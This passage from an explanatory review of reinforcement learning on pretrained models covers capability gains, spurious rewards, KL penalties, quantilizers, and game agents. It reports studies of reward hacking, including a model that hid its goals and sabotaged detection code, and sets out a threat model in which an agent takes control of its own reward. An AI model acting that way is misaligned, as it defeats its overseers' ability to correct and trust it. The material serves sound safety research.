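| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B, plus 100 combinations | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |

Before reinforcement learning, every model in the table performed each individual operation almost perfectly, but Qwen3 learned nothing from the reward until it had seen some combinations. Gemma seemed to start from the same position, but Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for it to learn from. In the middle rows, both pass@1 and pass@64 rise sharply, so training did more than increase the frequency of solutions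 that were already common. The tasks are artificial and the models small, but the results fit both sides of the dispute. When the starting model already succeeds fairly often, training mostly makes it more reliable. When it rarely succeeds, training can greatly extend what it solves within a realistic number of attempts, but training stalls if it never succeeds.

The dispute also depends on the definition of a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts solving a problem as a new ability only if the original model could not solve it with unlimited attempts. Almost nothing meets this definition, because language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero. As Yue and colleagues note, even uniform sampling would eventually produce a correct solution. Limiting the number of attempts makes the question meaningful, but the answer then depends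 on the limit.

Other experiments locate the gain within individual responses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version trained with reinforcement learning, using 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's choice replaced the base model's. These replacements made up about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised pass@1 to 13.2%. At 256 attempts the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the mixture kept more of the base model's variety. Training changed few token choices, but each change affected all the text after it, and responses became about twice as long.

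*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out existing ability, while longer training can add some new reasoning.

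### Gains from random rewards

If a reward carries no information about which answers are right, any improvement must come from elsewhere. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% before this training. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1, and rewarding responses by coin toss added 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve or got worse with the wrong-label or coin-toss rewards.

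The Qwen model's use of code helps explain the difference. In 65% of its responses, it worked through the problem by writing Python code, although it could not run the code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share of responses with code to over 90%, even with useless rewards.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08 because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that training triggers memorised answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems were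 newer than the models' training data, rewards other than correct ones changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, which is consistent with some memorisation.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found similar gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared a version of OLMo-2 from the end of general pretraining with one trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected data. They then trained both versions on identical responses with identical random rewards, so only the starting model differed. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Results varied widely between runs, and random rewards are not a reliable way to train a model.

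The same study shows that a model's starting accuracy is a poor predictor of the accuracy it can reach through training. Two OLMo-2 versions both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

### How tightly training holds to the starting model

Developers now use a very weak KL penalty in reasoning training, or none at all. InstructGPT's penalty coefficient, β, was 0.02. Yue and colleagues tested 0.001, and NVIDIA used 0.0001 in its long run. DAPO, an influential open recipe from 2025, removes the penalty, as GLM-5's developers did in reasoning training. The usual argument is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length, and a penalty would limit that movement.

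The formula for the optimum shows how weak these penalties are. A response with a probability of one in 10⁹⁴ needs a reward advantage of about 216β to become as likely as a common one. At β = 0.001, that is about 0.22, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so this is only a rough guide. In principle, the penalised optimum could favour even the 20-token string from the earlier example, but this doesn't happen in practice because training would never sample the string.

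A small KL coefficient can still affect the course of training. The NVIDIA researchers kept the penalty because it stabilised training and preserved variety in a model that could already reason at length. But as the policy moved away from the reference, the KL term began to dominate the training loss and progress slowed, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the trained policy. After a few resets, the penalty no longer measures distance from the original model. By contrast, when Yue and colleagues tested a penalty with β at 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

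Experiments support Lambert's point that reinforcement learning tends to stay near the starting policy even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL term with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the supervised models lost much of theirs. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

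On-policy training, in which the model learns from its own samples, appears to keep it close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested four algorithms on the science questions. The two that used the model's own samples kept it close to the original, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers, while the two that used a fixed set of outside responses moved it further away.

Suppose the starting model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, and spreads the other 0.8 over wrong answers. Keeping only its correct samples raises their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The resulting policy has a KL divergence from the starting model of ln(1/0.2) = 1.6 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. If human demonstrations all used the rarer answer, supervised fine-tuning would train the model towards giving only that answer, which has a divergence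 of ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. The rewards must be 0 or 1, the set of responses must be finite, and any mixture of two available policies must also be available. Neural networks don't generally meet the last condition, so the evidence for them is mainly experimental. The closest always-correct policy can still be far away if the starting model is rarely right. For a model that is right once in a million attempts, the distance is 13.8 nats.

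### Effects on conduct

The starting model also influences behaviour that the reward does not measure, such as coherence in the experiments on style by Ziegler and colleagues. It can influence conduct too, because human text contains a lot of politeness, explanation and disapproval of cheating. A model that imitates this text starts with some of these norms, but also with some tendency to produce insults and falsehoods.

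What a model already tends to write also affects which flaws in a reward it learns to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted errors in an automatic grader for arithmetic problems. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger gained and how often the model already produced it. An error that the model never triggers does no harm, because training can reinforce only responses the model produces.

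Pretraining may also affect what a model learns from cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as reasoning about hiding its goals and cooperating with fictional attackers. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF afterwards restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but misbehaviour persisted in some tasks where the model acted as an agent.

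Changing the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. The researchers explain that pretraining had linked cheating with other bad conduct, and that the new prompt broke the link. If so, the human-imitation prior led the model to associate cheating with wrongdoing, and this association caused learning to cheat to produce wider misbehaviour. An agent without such a prior would probably not generalise in this way, but it would also start with no norms against cheating.

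## What a KL penalty guarantees for different reference policies

The guarantee from a KL penalty depends on how the reference policy behaves. Random behaviour, the agent's own earlier policy and a finished controller for a similar task can all serve as references without any human data. A trusted person would be a much better reference, but nobody can write down the probabilities of a person's actions. Developers instead use a network trained to imitate people, which can remove most of the protection that a trusted person would provide as the reference.

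### A uniformly random policy

The simplest reference gives every action the same probability. If there are n actions, the divergence of a policy π from this reference is

KL(π ‖ uniform) = ln n − H(π)

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −ln π(a) over the actions it takes, which measures how varied its choices are. Since ln n is constant, penalising the divergence is equivalent to adding a bonus of β × H(π) to the reward, like the bonus for randomness in Contrastive Preference Learning. Training with this bonus is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

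The entropy bonus keeps the agent trying different actions and makes it spread its choices across equally good solutions, but it doesn't favour any action over another. Suppose a robot chooses one of 10 actions at each of 100 steps. A policy that always follows one fixed sequence has a KL divergence of 100 × ln 10 ≈ 230 nats from the uniform policy. This is true whether the sequence carries a box to a shelf or throws it at someone, so a KL limit strict enough to rule out the harmful sequence would also rule out the useful one.

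### The previous version of the policy

Many algorithms measure distance from the policy as it was before the latest update. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the KL divergence of each update, and PPO usually gets a similar effect by clipping, as does GRPO. These algorithms limit the change because experience gathered with the old policy is a poor guide to how a very different policy would perform.

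*Trust region* means the neighbourhood in which the old data are still reliable. *OSIL* (2026), a paper on learning safe policies from recorded behaviour, proves an inequality that shows why small steps are safer:

J(new) ≥ J(old) − (2ε / (1 − γ)) × √KL_max

J is the expected total reward, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. KL_max is the largest value of KL(old ‖ new) in any situation, and ε is the most that a single action can change the new policy's expected total. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total is at most 100. If ε = 1, a KL_max of 0.0001 nats limits the loss to 2, and 0.01 nats limits it to 20.

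These limits restrict each update but not the total change over many updates. Suppose a controller draws a motor force from a bell curve of fixed width, and each update shifts the curve by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each update then has a divergence of 0.005 nats from the previous policy. After 100 shifts in the same direction, the divergence from the original policy is 50 nats, which is 100 times the sum of the divergences of the individual updates. If the reward favours a harmful strategy, a trust region only makes the agent approach it gradually, which gives people more chances to notice.

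### A trained policy with no human source

A fully trained policy from an earlier run can also serve as a fixed reference. The penalty then preserves that policy's behaviour, good or bad. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It maximised its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly and never completed the race. If designers corrected the reward but kept this policy as the reference, the penalty would discourage the new policy from abandoning the circling.

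The practical advantage of such a reference is that engineers can calculate its probabilities exactly and test it as often as they like. If it causes no accidents in a million episodes, its accident rate is probably below three in a million. The earlier bound on rare events then limits the accident rate of any policy within 1 nat of the reference to about 13% in the same environment. That is a weak guarantee for so much testing, and it does not carry over to conditions that the tests left out.

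### A trusted person

If the reference were a trusted person's own policy, the same bound would limit how likely the fine-tuned model is to do anything that person almost never does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the person would not have to be trustworthy in every way, as long as they reliably avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear.

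KL divergence suits this purpose because it is infinite for any policy that sometimes does what the person never does. Cohen and colleagues compare it with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.05 on that distance would allow a 5% chance of a disaster that the person would never cause. They prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely than under the reference. When the reward is flawed, designers most want to prevent those actions.

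Closeness to a person would still not guarantee good results, since heavy-tailed errors in the reward can let a policy score very highly with little KL divergence and without doing anything useful. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) explains that KL closeness to an expert limits how far a policy's expected reward and expected cost can differ from the expert's. But calculating KL(policy ‖ expert) requires the expert's probabilities. Recordings of the expert only allow training on the reverse direction, KL(expert ‖ policy), which heavily penalises a policy for missing things the expert does but barely penalises it for sometimes doing things the expert never does.

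### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits departures from the reference and gives an explicit bound on harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the reference's probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the reference would do. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), suggests weighting each action in the reference by how likely a person is to take it.

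No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. Suppose each action also has a cost c(a), never negative, that the reward leaves out. Adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the reference

This guarantee holds for every cost function, so the designers do not need to know what the reward omits. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee earns more expected reward. To satisfy the inequality for every cost function, a strategy must give each action at most 1/q times its reference probability. Within that limit, a strategy earns the most expected reward by giving the highest-scoring actions the full multiple until the probabilities add up to 1.

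If no actions tie, the quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. Its guarantee is much stronger than the one a KL budget of that size provides. If the reference causes an accident in one in a million episodes, the quantilizer causes one in at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same KL divergence could cause an accident in 38% of episodes.

The bound weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If it quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but good plans may be very rare among those the reference would produce.

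The guarantee also depends on the hidden cost never being negative, or at least on hidden benefits being limited. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000, so the person does no harm on average. If the harmful actions score slightly higher on the stated reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those and loses 1,000 every time. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a performance guarantee.

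Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, using human demonstrations and deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while the true goal was to stay up and travel far. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than it on the true goal in each. Compared with pure imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on a car-driving task and on video pinball. The theory gave a meaningful guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee was a poor predictor of which tasks would benefit.

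Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits of this kind as an inefficient safeguard, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic question of where trusted distributions come from. It compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. The method is safe if the heap is mostly good.

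### A model of a person

For language models, the reference policy has so far come from pretraining. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a pretrained model as a predictor of whatever process produced its training data, which can include text written by other AI systems. Such a predictor is not exactly a model of a trusted person. But Cohen and colleagues show that there would be a problem even if all the data came from trustworthy people.

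KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to a model of a person, and the model close to the person, while the policy is far from the person. Suppose the person would take some action once in a billion times, and the model gives it a probability of 1%. KL(person ‖ model) is only 0.01 nats, so correcting the error would barely reduce the training loss. For a policy that always takes the action, KL(policy ‖ person) is 20.7 nats, but KL(policy ‖ model) is only 4.6. If a policy must stay within 5 nats of its reference, it can take the action at most about 27% of the time when the reference is the person, but every time when the reference is the model. If the person would never take the action, KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite for any policy that sometimes takes it, however small the other two divergences are.

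Cohen and colleagues then show that a very careful imitator must make errors of this kind. They study a Bayesian imitator, which predicts with a weighted average of many candidate explanations of the person's behaviour and increases the weight of those that predict well. In the version called Solomonoff induction, the candidates are all possible computer programs for making predictions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs start with more weight, which is a mathematical form of Occam's razor.

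Their Theorem 1 concerns an event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, for any target value below the maximum expected reward, there is a policy that beats the target and whose KL divergence from the imitator is less than Δ bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. U is the reward function, v is the target, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the whole history so far. The constant d accounts for the length of the code that searches for a good policy.

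The proof pairs every program with a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the person will do whatever earns high reward. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, so the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Data from before E cannot change their relative weight, because both programs predict it equally well. Since every program has such a copy, at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight is on programs that predict reward-seeking behaviour when E happens. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

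If the extra code took 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats of KL divergence. The policy can then seek reward for the rest of its existence without adding to this total. An allowance of 0.01 nats per action would reach 69 nats after about 7,000 actions. The agent could also imitate people until something unprecedented happened, and use its KL allowance then. The bound does not depend on how careful the people were, so it holds even if they would never behave this way.

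Whether this is dangerous depends on what the agent must do to get high reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that it could get the most reward by taking control of the process that sets its reward and stopping people from interfering, that no safer strategy earns nearly as much, and that the agent is capable enough to find this one.

### Why more human data helps so slowly

More recordings of people make the imitator more accurate, but in Theorem 1 the amount of data affects the penalty's guarantee only through K(E). K(E) rises with more history because most simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe.

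Describing an event that has not happened yet does not take much longer as the agent's history grows. One such event is the number of steps reaching the next power of two. Its description only needs the exponent, which is about 20 after a million steps and 40 after a trillion, and the larger exponent takes roughly one more bit to write. A million times more data would therefore add only about 0.7 nats to the KL divergence of the reward-seeking policy in this example. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Some of the events used in that proof are extremely far in the future, but the next power of two arrives by the time the agent's history has doubled. They compare the result to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

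### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had only been pretrained. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate sentiment classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

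Mixtral was also the reference policy. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to restrain the agent once it found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the episode, and gradually raised the budget during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early in the episode to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats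 was too small for the spacing change, and the agent only partly succeeded in making the conversation silent.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | Preferred as better | Preferred as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

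With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the pretrained model does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, a consistently silent agent is more than 10 nats from real teachers, even when it is within 10 nats of the model. They did not count such conversations, so this is a judgement about the data. Their 10-nat agent was also not silent all the time.

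The experiment also shows why developers should track the total divergence rather than the average per token. Doubling the episode length to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the average allowance per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Most of the divergence came from the switch to silence, and a longer episode gave the agent more time to benefit from staying silent.

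### How far the result applies

Solomonoff induction is an idealisation that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and argue that if it fails, anyone building predictors that approach it should worry. Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian, although its training objective is the one a Bayesian would choose. A neural network could generalise differently and give either less or more probability to strange behaviour in new situations.

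The experiment supports only the part of the argument that says an imitator can give a simple, non-human behaviour enough probability for reinforcement learning to amplify it. The theorem also relies on reward-seeking policies being simple because a short program can search for them. The experiment did not test that step, since silence is simple for unrelated reasons, and it did not involve an agent taking control of its reward.

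In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter questioned whether imitation is the weaker component. If an agent can work out what would earn reward in a new situation, it can probably also work out what normal behaviour would look like there. Another replied that rewards can apply to behaviour outside people's habits, since someone might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that no person would have thought of. The reply seems right about goals with a clear result. It also implies that a reference good enough to block every unfamiliar method would block some valuable ones. Someone also suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the conversation as well as to its tokens, because a silent lesson would look odd in summary, but nobody in the discussion had tested this.

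The ordinary penalty can still be useful, since *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking. The difficulty is also specific to optimisation. A model that only imitates would produce its strangest behaviours about as rarely as their small probabilities imply, while a reinforcement learner searches for whichever of them earn high reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction.

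### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, the imitator introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also keeps many weighted explanations of the person, but it selects among them instead of averaging them. It ranks the explanations by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any selected explanation gives.

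Suppose the set contains two explanations. One gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to turning left, turning right and stopping, and the other gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The lowest values for each action are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the imitator asks the person to choose.

If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Theorem 4 in the 2024 paper follows in one line. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase the divergence from it, so

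KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ person)

Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the person it imitates. Programs that switch to reward-seeking after some new event lose their influence, because the imitator withholds probability from an action if even one explanation in its set disagrees. The true explanation stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight.

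The price is frequent questions, at least in the worst case. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

The total is finite, so questions become rarer, but with two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the limit is about 5 trillion. Results can be far better in practice. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator started with about half a million possible explanations and learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. It asked for help around 487 times in 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

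The guarantee requires the true explanation of the human's behavior to be among the candidates, which is unrealistic. Designers also have to choose α without knowing w. A person must be available to answer questions, or the agent must sometimes do nothing. Staying close to people also limits how far the agent can surpass them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) developed the idea for a reinforcement learner with a human mentor. It argues only informally that such an agent should modestly outperform its mentor.

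The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well at the scale of a language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because its models might all miss the same explanation.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that developers could run with existing models. The method draws a response from one of k models at random, then checks the probability that each of the k models gives it. The chance of accepting the response is the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k, where s is the number of models that the developers assume to be safe. If three models give a response probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.001, the method accepts it 75% of the time with s = 2 but only 0.75%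 of the time with s = 1. A response to which only one model gives a high probability is rarely accepted. After a set number of rejections, the method gives no answer.

Averaging over explanations can still be useful for estimating risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system that keeps every plausible explanation of its data and uses their average to estimate whether an action would cause harm. An explanation that nobody can rule out raises the estimated risk and makes this system more cautious, whereas in a reference policy the same kind of explanation makes an action more probable and so reduces the agent's KL penalty for taking it.

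## Human-imitation priors in games and robotics

In games, researchers can test what human data contributes by training similar agents with and without it. In most of these experiments the reward comes from the rules of the game instead of a reward model, so the comparisons mainly concern the starting policy and the KL penalty. Agents did not need human data to win at Go, but it helped them find behaviour that earned rewards in StarCraft II and Minecraft, and helped them play with people in the board game Diplomacy.

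### Go and chess

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games. It then improved by playing against copies of itself (self-play). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and used no human games, yet it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

Go suits this kind of training. The rules give an exact reward, and even a game between two random players has a winner, so the agent can learn from the start. Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Sound self-play methods for such games converge to a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average against any opponent (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). The agent therefore doesn't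 need to know how people play.

AlphaZero, which extended the approach to chess, also has a form of KL penalty built into its search. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and at each position it next tries the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (N(a) + 1)

Q(a) is the estimated result of move a, τ(a) is the probability that a policy network gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out that this rule approximately maximises the expected result minus a penalty for KL divergence from τ. The constant c helps set the strength of the penalty, much as β does in RLHF.

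In AlphaZero, τ is the agent's own network, trained by self-play. Jacob and colleagues instead used networks trained to imitate people. The strongest chess network they tested predicted 53.2% of the moves of players at its target level, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. In Go, search raised the figure from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the agent with search won more than 90% of its games against the network alone and also predicted human moves better. This is probably because strong players plan ahead, which a network that only imitates their moves does poorly.

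Agents trained without the human prior still play these games at a superhuman level, but often in a style that people find hard to understand.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is also a contest between two players, but it is much harder to explore at random. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it loses more often until it learns to use them, so after small experiments it goes back to ground units.

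The StarCraft II agent AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. Reinforcement learning then started from this policy and penalized KL divergence from it. Some agents also received a reward for following strategies sampled from human games, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. The researchers tested these uses of human data in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of the game's three races.

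| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| All of these, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" bot scores 418, so the agent without human data learned very little. Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty added only 84 points to the imitation policy's score, enough to win about 62% of games against that policy. Adding the penalty gave another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the agent trained without it. Vinyals and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the agent exploring a wide range of human strategies throughout training.

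The full version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, while a version trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. Learning from scratch failed within a fixed training budget, but a larger budget or a different method might do better. For example, OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 succeeded without human games, although experts had designed extra rewards to guide their learning.

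A fixed human reference is also less useful if the imitator is weak. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft agent whose imitation policy lost to players in a lower league than AlphaStar's imitation policy had reached. Its developers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the agent's own earlier policy, which improves as training continues. A KL penalty also affects the style of StarCraft agents. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) compares three small agents and reports that the one without a KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy.

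### Minecraft

Random exploration is even less useful in Minecraft. Chopping one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that attacks at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Many internet videos show people chopping trees, but they do not record which keys the players pressed.

Internet videos of gameplay usually don't include the players' key presses and mouse movements, so Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a network to infer them. They trained it on about 2,000 hours of play by hired contractors, whose actions they had recorded. The network inferred each action from the video frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting what a player will do next because the later frames show the action's effect. The researchers then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of internet video and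 trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

The agent was then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Making the pickaxe requires a long sequence of items, and the agent earned a reward for each. A KL term penalised divergence from the pretrained policy.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Occasional sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
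| Imitation of general gameplay videos | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Further imitation of early-game videos | Yes | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Further imitation of early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The best agent also made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15%, and made the diamond pickaxe in 12%.

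In an hour of play, the largest pretrained policy made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Even the policy's low rate is enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen the behaviour, which is the benefit of coverage. The agent that started from general gameplay videos never learned to smelt iron, probably because its starting policy almost never smelted it, even when it had the materials.

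The run without a KL penalty failed for a different reason. The agent had to learn to collect logs reliably before it could earn rewards for later steps, and Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe in the meantime. The penalty preserves skills that do not yet earn a reward. The delay before reward matters less when a language model already produces some complete, correct answers, which may help explain why developers of reasoning models can often omit the penalty.

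An agent can also solve the exploration problem without imitation. Dreamer, which practises inside a learned world model, later collected diamonds in Minecraft without human data, although with simpler controls.

### Why self-play fails to match human conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. An attack often needs support from a second unit, which can belong to another player, so players have to cooperate even though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their moves.

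Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, one network proposes possible actions for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. A search then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. DORA plays its part of that equilibrium, and training adjusts both networks to match the search results. Since a player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions, the search also tries variations on promising ones and adds those that do better to the candidates.

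In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. But in the seven-player game, where an equal share of the score is 14.3%, a single DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. DORA also did badly against agents from a second training run that differed only in its random seed. One agent from either run scored between 3% and 8% against six from the other.

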